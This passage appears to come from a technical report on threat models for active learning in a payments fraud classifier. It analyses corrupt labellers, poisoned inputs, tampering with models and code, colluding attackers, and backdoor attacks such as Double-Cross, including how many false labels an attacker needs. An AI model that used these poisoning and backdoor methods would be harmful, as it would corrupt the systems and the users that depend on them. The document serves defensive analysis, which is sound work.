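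The theorem states that if such a class is learnable in polynomial time from equivalence queries and truthful membership queries, it is also learnable in polynomial time from equivalence queries and malicious membership queries. The running time may grow with L. The proof converts any algorithm built for truthful answers into one that survives lies:

1. Run the original algorithm, pass it the oracle's answers, and keep a record of them.
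2. Whenever the algorithm proposes a rule, make an equivalence query. Store any counterexample permanently with its true label.
3. If the counterexample contradicts a recorded answer, the oracle has lied. Delete the recorded answers, keep the counterexamples, and start again.
4. Before each membership query, look for the example among the stored counterexamples. The oracle then gets no second chance to lie about it.

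Each restart permanently removes at least one lie, so there can be at most L + 1 runs. Each run is also short. By closure, the class contains the true rule with the current lies built in, and this modified rule isn't much longer than the true one. The original algorithm must therefore reach the modified rule in reasonable time unless a counterexample exposes a lie first. If it reaches that rule, the only counterexamples left are examples about which the oracle lied.

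Closure also makes the true rule with lies built in a candidate, and a learner cannot distinguish it from the true rule using membership answers alone. The theorem therefore describes how to recover from lies with the help of a truthful source, and a threat model that relies on it needs an eighth field to name that source. Angluin and Slonim, who also keep equivalence queries truthful, defend the assumption by imagining a learner that predicts events and later sees how they turned out. For the payments company, the source might be losses that the finance team traces to refunds the classifier passed. These losses come to light weeks late, and only for frauds that somebody notices. If the attacker can also hide them, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

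A lie is at least as harmful as a refusal on the same example, because a learner that can cope with lies can replace every "I don't know" with an arbitrary label. Angluin and colleagues designed a class of rules to show how much more harmful lies can be. With 20 basic examples and four refusals, 36 queries are enough. If the oracle can lie instead, their formula gives a minimum of 4,844. They left open whether lies can ever make learning infeasible in polynomial time where refusals do not.

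Refusals can also slow learning. In another of their constructions, each refusal roughly doubles the number of queries needed, so a rule learnable from ten truthful answers takes at least 63 queries with three refusals. They also consider a lenient standard of success that lets the final rule label the refused examples in any way. That seems fair for a blurry image between a 5 and a 7, which has no correct label. It would be a mistake in a fraud classifier, because a corrupt reviewer would refuse to label exactly the refunds that matter.

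### What one lie does to a binary search

The cut-off example from the beginning shows the damage a malicious answer does when there is no truthful source to correct it. Using 1,023 transactions keeps the count simple, because the cut-off can then fall in 1,024 places and binary search finds it with exactly ten truthful answers.

A single lie on the first query leaves the learner at the midpoint, wherever the real cut-off is. In the worst case, all 1,023 transactions are fraudulent and the classifier passes 512 of them. A later lie causes fewer errors, at most 256 on the second query, 128 on the third and one on the tenth.

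Now suppose the company labels all 1,023 transactions and picks the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels. One flipped label can move this cut-off by at most two places. The true cut-off contradicts only the flipped label, while a cut-off three places away contradicts at least two labels, so it isn't chosen. A cut-off two places away can tie with the true one if the attacker flips one of the two labels between them. Similarly, m flipped labels move the cut-off by at most 2m places. To shift it by 512 places, the attacker has to flip at least 256 labels, whereas one flipped label could be enough against binary search.

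The number of lies an attacker needs to mislead a binary search depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose the true cut-off lies just above transaction 300 and the attacker wants transaction 800 to pass. A lie about transaction 512 moves the cut-off only to 512, and a second lie, about transaction 768, moves it only to 768, so the attacker needs a third lie to get past 800. With full labelling, the same result would take at least 250 false labels.

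Binary search saves labels by asking only questions whose answers it cannot work out from earlier ones, which also makes it fragile. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 sequences, and each points to a different cut-off, so no sequence can reveal a mistake. Full labelling collects another 1,013 answers that binary search would not need from a truthful labeller, and these outvote the lie.

Kriķis (1998), in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries*, observes that algorithms designed for error-free answers often cannot tolerate even one error. They may output a wrong rule, conclude that no rule fits, run forever or crash. A crash would alert the company to the problem, whereas binary search finishes on time with the wrong cut-off.

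### What repetition buys

*Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys fifty years of research on searching with false answers, treating the problem as a game between two players. The Responder thinks of an object, and the Questioner has to identify it by asking questions, some of which the Responder answers falsely. This is the Rényi-Ulam game. According to the mathematics site Theorem of the Day, Rényi devised it in 1961 and Ulam popularised it in the 1970s.

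Suppose the reviewer may lie once and is not persistent, so asking again can bring a different answer. The learner could ask each of the ten questions three times and take the majority, for 30 queries. It needs fewer queries if it asks each question twice, and a third time only when the two answers disagree. One lie can cause only one disagreement, so this takes at most 21 queries.

A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries for any method. With q queries and at most one lie, each cut-off can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. The learner can always tell the cut-offs apart only if no two share a sequence. There are only 2^q sequences, so 2^q must be at least 1,024 × (q + 1). Thirteen queries are too few (8,192 < 14,336), but fourteen satisfy this inequality (16,384 > 15,360). Allowing for one lie therefore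 adds at least four queries to the original ten.

Theorem of the Day gives a small example in which the Responder picks a number from 0 to 15 and may lie at most once in seven answers. Each number allows eight answer sequences, one with no lie and seven with a single lie. The sixteen numbers therefore account for 128 sequences, which is every possible sequence of seven yes-or-no answers (2^7). The first four answers give the number in binary, and the other three make it possible to find any lie.

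The same count extends to more lies:

| Lies allowed | Queries if the learner repeats every question and takes the majority | Fewest queries that counting permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 50 | 18 |
| 3 | 70 | 21 |

The last column is a lower limit, and counting alone doesn't prove that any method reaches it. *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures* (Rivest, Meyer and colleagues) describes a method that comes close. It uses only comparisons with fixed values, and a question about one transaction is such a comparison here. For n candidates and up to E lies, it takes log₂ n + E·log₂ log₂ n + O(E·log₂ E) comparisons in the worst case. With 1,024 candidates, the middle term is about 3.3 queries per lie. Protection against a few scattered lies therefore takes few extra queries, if the questions are well chosen and the limit on lies holds.

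A simpler check is to repeat two of the ten questions. The final cut-off depends only on the answers that the transaction just below it is legitimate and the one just above it is fraudulent, so it is correct if both are true. If the repeated answers match the earlier ones, an oracle that can lie only once cannot have misled the company, and the search has taken 12 queries. If they don't match, the company has to find out which answer was false and may have to resume the search in the discarded half, which takes up to ten more queries.

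Repeating a query does not help against a persistent liar. The reviewer who called transaction 512 legitimate will do so every time. Angluin and colleagues conclude that against persistent errors a learner has to use groups of related queries. In the cut-off example, these are queries about neighbouring transactions. If the true cut-off is at 300, a truthful answer about transaction 511 is "fraud", which contradicts "legitimate" for 512.

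If the reviewer can lie about only one transaction, checking one more neighbour on each side of the cut-off either exposes a contradiction or shows that the cut-off is at most one place out. It cannot rule out an error of one place, because a lie about the transaction beside the cut-off looks the same as a cut-off one place over. The check also works only if a single cut-off separates legitimate transactions from fraudulent ones. In real payment data, legitimate and fraudulent purchases are often for the same amount, so a contradiction between neighbours is much weaker evidence of a lie.

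If asking the same person again does not help, asking a different person can. In the crowd study, one method collected several workers' labels for each film plot. It produced the best classifier, even though it obtained only about four labelled plots per round, three of them correct. Another method picked the single most suitable worker for each plot. It produced the worst classifier, even though it obtained about 28 labelled plots on the same budget, 13 of them correct. The gain from using several workers depends on their making different mistakes, but bribed reviewers can agree to make the same ones.

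### What the oracle knows when it answers

Angluin and Slonim define an adaptive adversary, which they call "on-line". Its choices may depend on the true rule and on everything that has happened so far, including earlier queries, earlier answers and the learner's earlier random choices, but not on anything that has yet to happen. In their model this adversary picks the counterexamples, but the definition suits a reviewer equally well.

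An adversary gains nothing by adapting its lies during the search if the learner is deterministic. As Angluin and colleagues note, the adversary can then be treated as having chosen every lie in advance. An adversary who knows the algorithm, the pool and the true labels can simulate the whole search and see which questions the learner will ask.

Binary search shows how knowledge and adaptation differ. Suppose that an attacker has to choose one transaction to lie about before the search begins:

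- If the attacker doesn't know how the learner picks its queries and chooses at random, the learner will ask about that transaction only about 1% of the time, since it queries ten out of 1,023.
- If the attacker knows that the learner uses binary search, the best choice is often transaction 512, because the learner is certain to ask about it first.
- If the learner picks its first query at random from the middle 512 transactions, even an informed attacker has only a 1 in 512 chance of guessing it. The search then takes at most 11 queries instead of 10.

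Randomising the first query gives no protection against an attacker who decides how to answer after seeing it, because that attacker can lie whichever query comes first. A human reviewer can always do this, because reviewers see each transaction before they label it. The company should therefore treat reviewers as adaptive by default.

The queries also reveal information. A reviewer who receives transaction 512 and then transaction 768 can probably guess the method by the third question. Under uncertainty sampling, a reviewer who labels 50 transactions a week gradually learns which kinds of payment the classifier is uncertain about. Keeping the scores off the review screen slows this but does not prevent it.

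### From the weakest oracle to the strongest

Combining the fields gives a rough scale.

| Oracle | What it can do | What helps the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random refuser | Leaves random examples unanswered | Asking about related examples |
| 2. Adversarial refuser | Chooses which examples to leave unanswered | Sending refused examples to someone else |
| 3. Random, not persistent | Errs independently on every request | Repeating the question |
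| 4. Random, persistent | Errs at random, but repeats the same answer | Related examples and more labels |
| 5. Systematic | Errs on a whole kind of example without meaning to | A source that does not share the mistake |
| 6. Liar with a fixed list | Chooses in advance which examples to lie about | Unpredictable queries and related examples |
| 7. Adaptive liar | Decides on each lie after seeing the query and all earlier ones | A limit on the number of lies, or a truthful source |

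Only parts of this order are provable. Lies are at least as hard to handle as refusals on the same examples. Persistent errors are at least as hard as varying ones, because a learner can always make a varying oracle persistent by keeping its first answer and never asking again. An algorithm built for a persistent liar therefore also works against one who wavers, which makes persistence the safer assumption when the company is unsure. As for random errors and chosen ones, Angluin and colleagues cite algorithms by Goldman, Kearns and Schapire that tolerate high rates of persistent random noise but only modest rates of persistent malicious noise. (Learning theorists also use "malicious noise" for attacks that alter the examples themselves, which none of these oracles can do.)

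The other placements are judgement calls, and they depend on how many queries the behaviour affects. A reviewer who refuses every query about refunds does more harm than one who errs at random on 1% of transactions, even though refusal ranks lower in the table.

A corrupt reviewer in the fraud pool belongs in the last row but sees only about two of the week's 40 false refunds. If all 20 reviewers honestly misunderstood how the refund scheme works, they would belong in row 5 and could mislabel all 40.

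## Telling label tampering apart from input and model tampering

The company may find that its classifier has started to approve false refunds. A reviewer may have lied, but a merchant could also have fed the learner misleading transactions, or someone with access to the training server could have replaced the model. All three attacks produce the same symptom but need different repairs. If the fault is in the model file and the company pays reviewers to relabel a month of transactions, the new labels will just match the old ones.

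### What the attacker can write

The effects of these attacks overlap, so it is safer to classify them by what the attacker can write:

- In label tampering, the attacker writes the answer attached to a transaction. The amount, merchant and time stay as they were.
- In input tampering, the attacker writes the transaction itself, by altering a real one or adding a new one, whoever labels it later.
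- In model tampering, the attacker writes the model's parameters or the code that trains it.

In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly divide attacks on training data into those that change labels, those that change inputs, and those that change both or use invented examples. They treat attacks on a model's parameters or structure separately. They find that most backdoor attacks change both input and label. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. For example, a model with a backdoor might pass every refund ending in 37 cents.

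A threat model for a security audience will probably have to use the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), lists six attacker capabilities for models that classify or predict.

| NIST capability | Meaning | Example in the fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or modifies training samples | A merchant submits transactions that the learner is likely to select |
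| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | An intruder replaces the model file |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the finished model | A fraudster splits a refund into smaller ones to get it through |
| Label limit | The attacker does not control the labels of training samples | The merchant has no influence over the reviewers |
| Source code control | The attacker modifies the learning code or a library it uses | An engineer edits the program that combines reviewers' answers |
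| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and sees the outputs | A fraudster tries small refunds to learn which ones pass |

"Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, while the other five entries are powers. In clean-label poisoning, which works under this restriction, the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. Ordinary poisoning assumes that the attacker also controls the labels of the poisoned samples.

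None of the six entries describes an attacker who controls only labels, as a corrupt reviewer does, but Vassilev and colleagues do list labels separately among the things an attacker might control during training. A company that works from the six capabilities should add the missing case, for instance as "Training data control, labels only, up to 50 a week; cannot add, remove or alter transactions."

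Source code control also matters more in active learning than in ordinary training, because the acquisition function is code. An attacker could edit it so that the learner never selects refunds from new merchants. The classifier would then get no more labels for the kind of fraud the attacker cares about, even though the attacker had not touched any label, transaction or parameter.

### Access, traces and repair

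| | Label tampering | Input tampering | Model tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A reviewer's account, or write access to stored answers | A merchant account, or write access to stored transactions | Write access to the model file, the training code or a library |
| Traces left | A real transaction with an answer that an honest second reviewer would contradict | Unusual transactions, possibly with correct labels | Sound data, but a model that the company cannot reproduce from it |
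| Does relabelling repair it? | Yes, once the company retrains | Only where the labels are wrong; otherwise the company has to remove the examples | No |
| Does it survive retraining? | Yes, while the false labels stay in the store | Yes, while the examples stay in the store | Altered code does; altered parameters do only if training starts from the altered model |

The last row depends on how the company retrains. If it builds a new model from scratch each week, a replaced model file does damage for a week at most. If it continues training from last week's model, as many teams do to save time, the attacker's parameters may persist for months.

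To find the cause, the company can rebuild the model from scratch with the stored data and a trusted copy of the code. If the rebuilt model catches the false refunds, someone probably tampered with the old model or its code. If the rebuilt model also passes them, the problem is more likely in the data, and a trusted expert can relabel a sample of the stored refunds. If many of the expert's labels differ from the stored ones, someone probably tampered with the labels. If few differ, the company should check where the transactions came from.

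Relabelling repairs less of the damage in active learning than the table suggests. Suppose an intruder flips the labels of all 40 false refunds each week for three weeks, after which the learner stops selecting such refunds. The company can correct the 120 false labels, but it will still lack the labels it would have collected in the following weeks. To get them, it has to go back to the transactions from that period and select again which ones to label.

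### How far false labels can push the error

Learning theory gives a limit on the damage from false labels. Suppose an attacker flips a fraction η of the labels in a training set, and the learner picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a collection that includes the true rule.

1. The true rule contradicts only the flipped labels, a fraction η, so the rule with the fewest training errors contradicts at most η of the labels as well.
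2. Wherever the two rules disagree, the label contradicts one of them, so they disagree on at most η + η = 2η of the examples.

The error on new transactions is therefore at most 2η plus sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows.

An attacker can reach this limit. Suppose 1,000 transactions include 100 false refunds, and the attacker flips the labels of 50 of those refunds. The true rule contradicts 50 labels. A rule that passes every refund also contradicts 50, so both rules fit the labels equally well. If the learner picks the second rule, it misclassifies all 100 false refunds, twice the number of flipped labels.

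The argument holds only if the training set is a random sample of the transactions the classifier will be used on. Active learning violates this condition by design, because it chooses which transactions to have labelled. In the binary search over 1,023 transactions, one lie in ten answers made η equal to 10%, yet the classifier could end up wrong on half of all transactions, far more than 20%.

### When the attacker writes the example too

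In the malicious noise model, the attacker gains control of each training example independently with probability η. The attacker can replace both the example and its label with anything, but cannot choose which examples to replace. Kearns and Li proved the limit of ε/(1+ε) mentioned earlier for this model. If η reaches that limit, no learner can guarantee an error below ε. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof that needs only two kinds of example.

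Suppose a fraction ε of honest transactions are refunds and the rest are ordinary purchases. Two rules are possible. One labels purchases legitimate and refunds fraudulent, and the other labels both legitimate.

1. Whenever the attacker gets hold of an example, the attacker replaces it with a refund that carries the wrong label.
2. Refunds with the right label then arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and refunds with the wrong label at a rate of η.
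3. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1+ε). The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of ε.

An attacker with a higher η can use the same strategy and leave the surplus examples unchanged. For ε = 0.10, the limit is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, so the attacker replaces 100 transactions in a batch of 1,100. Of the other 1,000, about 900 are purchases and 100 are correctly labelled refunds. The attacker's 100 replacements are refunds with the wrong label, so the learner receives about 100 refunds with each label.

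### Why label tampering is not the mild case

The error from false labels stays below 2η, while malicious noise can make learning impossible. These results don't establish that false labels do less damage, because the first gives the most error that an attack of a given size can cause, and the second gives the size of attack that makes a given accuracy impossible.

Label flipping and malicious noise can be compared by the share of examples an attacker must corrupt to defeat a 10% error target. The attacker who flipped labels needed 5%, or 50 in 1,000. No other learning method would have helped, because 50 refunds marked "fraud" and 50 marked "legitimate" look the same whichever rule is true. The attacker under malicious noise needed 9.1%, even though they could rewrite whole transactions.

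The label-flipper needed less because that attacker chose which labels to flip. An attacker who can change only labels, and cannot choose which ones, is much weaker. About 110 of the 1,100 transactions in the batch are refunds. If the attacker controls a random 9.1% of all labels, only about 10 of those belong to refunds. After the attacker flips them, the learner still sees about 100 correct refund labels and 10 false ones.

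Diochnos calls this malicious classification noise and shows that, for a learner that minimises training error, it is no harder than random classification noise, so the learner can tolerate any rate below 50% with enough labels. For random noise, 2·ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels are enough, where H is the number of candidate rules, δ the allowed probability of failure, ε the target error and η the noise rate. With 1,000 candidate rules, a 10% error target and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,300 labels when 10% are wrong and about 212,000 when 45% are wrong.

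Two dishonest reviewers who supply 10% of the labels are therefore less of a threat than Kearns and Li's limit suggests. If the company assigns transactions at random, the two will mislabel at most about a tenth of each kind of transaction, and honest labels will outnumber theirs nine to one. An intruder who can edit 5% of the stored answers is more dangerous than the two reviewers combined. This comparison assumes that the learner trains on a random sample, so it understates the risk for a learner that relies heavily on a few queries.

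A 10% target for average error can also hide the attack entirely, since passing all 40 of the week's false refunds adds only 4 percentage points of error. An intruder has to flip only 20 labels, 2% of the week's total, to leave the evidence on those refunds evenly balanced.

### When the attacker picks the examples

Theorists call an attacker "nasty" if it can choose which examples to corrupt and rewrite both the examples and their labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the attacker first sees the whole clean data set. The number of examples the attacker may corrupt is random and averages a fraction η of the total.

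A nasty attacker gains because each replacement also removes a piece of honest evidence. With 100 refunds in 1,000 transactions, replacing 50 of them leaves 50 correct labels against 50 false ones. Under malicious noise, most of the examples that fall to the attacker are ordinary purchases, so most of the honest refunds remain. The best error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. At η = 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%. (Rules that decide some cases at random can do better.)

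The fraud system faces attackers of all these types. The last column gives the share of training examples at which a 10% error target becomes unreachable in the worst case, assuming a random sample and unlimited computing time.

| Attacker | Can write | Who picks the examples | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt reviewers under random assignment | Labels | Chance | 50% |
| Intruder who can edit stored answers | Labels | The intruder | 5% |
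| Faulty data feed that lets an attacker replace random records | Transactions and labels | Chance | 9.1% |
| Intruder who can edit the whole training table | Transactions and labels | The intruder | 5% |

If an intruder can already pick the examples, being able to rewrite transactions does not lower the figure any further. It does allow other attacks, such as planting a backdoor, which may not change the average error because the hidden pattern hardly ever occurs in honest transactions.

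With unlimited computing time, a learner can search every candidate rule and keep its error roughly proportional to η under both kinds of noise. Blanc and colleagues study learners that must finish in a reasonable time, whose error depends on what they may assume about the data.

If the learner must work for every distribution of examples, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. When an efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm reaches about 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. For η = 5% and ε = 5.3%, this gives 10.1%, almost exactly the theoretical limit of 2η.

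If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For any factor r, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

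The gap is smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning their output doesn't change when the same example is added twice with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient algorithm exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Blanc and colleagues also prove, under the same cryptographic assumption, that the factor of two cannot be improved. A learner can use contradictions under malicious noise because the attacker must have made at least one of the two examples, which reveals something about the attacker's behaviour. A nasty attacker can avoid leaving a contradiction by overwriting the honest example.

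The large gap depends on a class of rules built for the proof, so it is not evidence that fraud classifiers have this weakness. But it does mean that the company should not rely on a guarantee for malicious noise when the threat is an intruder who picks which records to corrupt. The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to train several models and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Blanc and colleagues point out that this fails under nasty noise, because the models and the held-out data need not be independent. A company that stores its test labels with its training labels has this problem.

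### Separate sources for examples and labels

These results concern training sets that arrive already labelled. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) extends malicious noise to active learning, where the learner draws unlabelled examples from one source and asks another for the labels it wants. With probability η, the attacker chooses both the example and its label, and can base both on the learner's current state and everything that has happened so far.

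Their algorithm learns linear separators, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In outline it works like this:

1. Start from a rough rule.
2. Query only examples in a narrow band around the rule's boundary, where the remaining candidate rules still disagree appreciably.
3. Give less weight to outliers in the band, since the attacker may have planted them.
4. Fit a better rule to the band, narrow the band and repeat.

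Each round reduces the error by a constant factor, so the number of labels grows with a power of log(1/ε), whereas a passive learner's grows with 1/ε. The algorithm tolerates malicious noise up to a constant multiple of ε, which is within a constant factor of Kearns and Li's limit. A companion algorithm does the same for "adversarial label noise", in which the attacker changes only labels and must choose how to change them before the first example appears.

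The narrow band helps explain why the tolerable noise has to shrink with the error target. An attacker who controls 1% of the pool can put all of those transactions in the band. If the band holds 10% of honest transactions, about 9% of the transactions in it are the attacker's. If it narrows to 2% of honest transactions, the attacker's share rises to about a third.

The guarantee is of limited use to the payments company. It requires data that form a single cloud, spread equally in every direction, such as a bell curve, but payment data probably fall into many clusters. It also assumes the attacker fixed any false label when the example was created, whereas a reviewer can lie about a legitimate transaction and can decide to do so after seeing the query.

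The company's threat model should use the same separation and record who can write transactions, who can write answers, and whether anyone can do both. A merchant can write only its own transactions, and a reviewer can write only the answers to 50 queries a week. An employee with full access to the training table can write both.

### Attackers who work together

Two people with different kinds of access can do more together than either could alone. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such combinations. It uses "collusion" for any attackers who coordinate so that the result of one attack makes another more effective, not just for reviewers who agree on their answers.

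They describe each attacker by seven items:

- the attacker's role in the pipeline
- the objective
- whether the attacker breaks the prescribed procedure or only watches
- whether the attack adapts to the model's responses
- knowledge of the model
- how often the attacker can query the model
- knowledge of the training data

The eight roles on their list run from the data owner to the client who uses the finished model, and none of them is a labeller. The scheme allows new roles, so the company can add "reviewer".

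Duddu and colleagues say that this notation allows an operation for combining two attackers, but they do not define one. In practice they combine attackers by matching what one attack produces with what another needs:

1. List what the first attack changes or reveals.
2. List what would make the second attack more effective.
3. Cross out anything the second attacker already has.
4. If an item remains on both lists, and the first attack moves it in the helpful direction, expect collusion to pay.

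They used the matching to explain 40 earlier papers and tested five new predictions. In one test, the second attacker tried to tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a training set. The attacker was right 70% of the time without help and 99% with a stolen copy of the model. Another test supported the prediction that poisoning a model would not help someone trying to copy it. On a set of images in 100 classes, poisoning reduced the copy's accuracy from about 56% to 35%, but it also reduced the original's from 62% to 34%, so the copy was no worse than the model it imitated. They describe the method as a heuristic based on correlations.

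Their two types of collusion pair an attacker at training time with one who attacks the finished model, or pair two who both attack the finished model. Neither type covers two attackers at training time, and the fraud system is exposed to that. Suppose reviewer 14 is corrupt and an engineer controls the program that assigns transactions. Alone, the reviewer sees about two of the week's 40 false refunds, and the engineer changes no labels. But the engineer can choose which transactions the reviewer labels. If the engineer sends every refund from a new merchant to reviewer 14, all 40 fit within that reviewer's 50 queries, so together they can produce 40 false labels instead of the two they could produce separately.

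The company should therefore record what each attacker can do and what each one lacks. It can then leave out combinations that only give an attacker what they already have, which keeps the list short. For example, an intruder who can edit every stored answer gains nothing from the engineer's help, so the company need not analyse that pair.

A colluder also need not lie. Reviewer 14 could answer all 50 queries truthfully and tell a fraud ring which kinds of refund keep appearing, which would reveal the kinds the classifier finds hardest. Duddu and colleagues would call such a reviewer "honest but curious". No check on labels would detect the leak, because the labels are correct.

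Duddu and colleagues also discuss, but do not test, collusion over several rounds in which the first attacker adjusts to the second one's success. Weekly retraining makes such rounds possible. After each update, the fraud ring tries a few refunds and tells the reviewer which types still fail. The reviewer then mislabels those types.

### Five incidents in the fraud system

| Incident | What the attacker wrote | Category | Where the repair starts |
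|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes 40 stored answers from "fraud" to "legitimate" | Answers | Label tampering | Restore or relabel the answers, then retrain |
| A merchant makes 300 harmless refunds, which reviewers correctly mark "legitimate", to prepare for false ones | Transactions | Input tampering, clean-label | Remove or down-weight the merchant's transactions; relabelling changes nothing |
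| An employee adds 100 invented refunds already marked "legitimate" | Transactions and their answers | Input tampering with control of labels | Delete the records, since there is no true label to restore |
| An engineer makes the aggregation program count "unsure" as "legitimate" | Code | Model tampering, although the symptom is false labels | Restore the code and recompute the labels from the reviewers' stored answers |
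| An engineer sends all refunds from new merchants to a corrupt reviewer, who passes them | Code and answers | Model tampering and label tampering together | Restore random assignment, then have honest reviewers relabel the refunds |

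## Accounting for inputs that exploit an honest oracle

A merchant with no access to the payments company's reviewers, label store or code can still influence what the company's classifier learns. The merchant chooses which transactions to submit, and the reviewers see those that the acquisition function selects. Even if all 20 reviewers answer every query truthfully, the merchant may be able to profit from their answers.

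### Getting selected and getting the label

The merchant first needs the learner to select its transactions for labelling. Suppose the merchant submits 500 of the 100,000 transactions in the pool. If the company labelled 1,000 at random, about five would be the merchant's. Under uncertainty sampling, all 500 could be selected if they look doubtful enough to the model, and they would fill half of the week's queries. If the company holds doubtful refunds before paying them, the merchant can learn what looks doubtful by watching which refunds go through at once.

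The merchant also needs the reviewers to give an answer it can use. Whether they do depends on the oracle, not the acquisition function, and the answer doesn't always have to be wrong.

| What the merchant submits | What honest reviewers answer | What the merchant gains |
|---|---|---|
| Odd but harmless purchases | "Legitimate", correctly | They use up queries that could have gone to false refunds |
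| Genuine refunds that share a rare feature, such as ending in 37 cents | "Legitimate", correctly | The classifier may learn to pass anything with that feature |
| False refunds with convincing paperwork | "Legitimate", wrongly | The classifier learns to pass this kind of fraud |

### An attack that depended on the oracle's mistakes

*Adversarial Active Learning* warned in 2014 that active learning adds weaknesses of its own and makes some existing ones worse. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe and criticise the attack that the 2014 paper used as a demonstration. The victim was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes of points with a straight line. One class was scattered around (2, 0) and the other around (−2, 0), so the best boundary was the vertical axis. The learner always queried the point closest to its current boundary.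 In each round the attacker added a point at that boundary, chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible once labelled, so the learner queried it.

The attack worked, but Miller and colleagues argue that it relied on an assumption that the 2014 paper doesn't state clearly. The attacker invented these points, so someone had to decide how to label them. Miller and colleagues read the paper as allowing the oracle to mislabel the points, which they consider crucial to the attack's success.

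In the cut-off example, suppose the true cut-off is at transaction 300 and the learner's current estimate is 500. The attacker submits a transaction close to 500, where the learner is least certain. An honest reviewer marks it "fraud", and the learner moves its estimate down towards 300. If the reviewer marks it "legitimate" instead, the estimate stays wrong for as long as the attacker keeps submitting such transactions. The learner and the attacker's inputs are the same in both cases, so whether the attack works depends on the assumption about the oracle.

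When the data has more than one feature, an attacker can still do some harm even if every label is truthful, because a correctly labelled point can tilt the boundary. Miller and colleagues tested this with an oracle that always labelled according to the best boundary. The learner started with ten labelled points and a pool of 190 unlabelled ones, and the attacker added one point per round. Averaged over ten trials, the attack raised the error of uncertainty sampling for the first 15 queries, but the learner then recovered, so learning was only delayed. In a footnote, Miller and colleagues add that mislabelling would probably make the damage last.

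Miller and colleagues repeated the test on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 5s from 6s and each image had 784 pixel values. The delay was much longer. The meaning of a truthful answer is less clear here, because some of the attacker's images were a 5 and a 6 superimposed. The oracle was a second classifier, trained on all the data, which always chose one digit or the other. People shown such images might disagree or refuse to answer, as they did with Lang and Baum's blurs between a 5 and a 7. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that human oracles can reject examples they can't classify, and so reject the attack. Their result on digits therefore depends on an oracle that never answers "unsure".

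They also object that the 2014 attacker knew too much, including the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of both classes. They call the second assumption "wholly unrealistic even for an inside attacker". Their own attacker knows less, but still knows the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary, far more than a merchant would.

Whether it is realistic to assume that an oracle mislabels depends on who the oracle is. Miller and colleagues consider frequent mislabelling unlikely in practice. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* later accepted the assumption as reasonable where the analyst is unreliable or an insider. The payments company should use the 2014 result for a merchant who has bribed a reviewer, and the 2017 result for a merchant acting alone. It also has to specify how reviewers should handle transactions that fit neither label, such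 as payments for nothing between two shops with the same owner.

### Mixing the queries

Miller and colleagues propose mixing uncertainty sampling, which picks the most uncertain example, with another rule. The learner uses the other rule with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise. The other rule can be random choice or "maximum expected utility", which picks the example whose label should most improve the model's predictions. The mixes in their experiments used maximum expected utility.

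The experiments used values of p from 0.25 to 0.75. A higher p gave a lower error under attack, and all the mixes performed about equally well without one. On the digits, pure uncertainty sampling was the best strategy without an attack and the worst with one. Purely random choice withstood the attack but learned less well without it. Selecting by expected utility alone picked too many examples from one class and led to a worse boundary. The results appear as curves averaged over ten trials, without percentages, and the attacker did not adapt its tactics to the mix.

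The effect on an attacker's share of the queries is easier to calculate when the company mixes uncertainty sampling with random choice. Suppose the merchant has 1,000 doubtful transactions in the pool, enough to fill the week's queries under pure uncertainty sampling. If the company picks 250 queries by uncertainty and 750 at random, the merchant gets all 250 and about seven or eight of the 750. This greatly reduces the merchant's share, but the merchant still supplies a quarter of the week's labels from 1% of the pool.

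Mixing in random queries may also do more harm in fraud detection than it did in these experiments, where the two classes were equally common. If the pool contains 100 false refunds, 750 random queries will find fewer than one on average. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* suggests choosing at random among several rules, including one that picks the examples most likely to belong to a category of interest. The company could use that rule to reserve some queries for suspected false refunds.

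### Double-Cross

A fraudster gains more from a classifier with a backdoor that lets chosen transactions through than from one that learns slowly. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, showed that an outsider can plant a backdoor by exploiting honest labellers. The attacker submits images that carry a faint pattern. For the attack to work, the learner has to select these images for labelling, people have to give them the label the attacker wants, and the retrained model has to associate the pattern with that label.

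The threat model treats the labellers and the training process as trusted. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters, but can submit unlabelled images and query the model. In the easier setting, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores and knows how it selects images. In the harder setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Preparing the pattern took up to about 520,000 queries.

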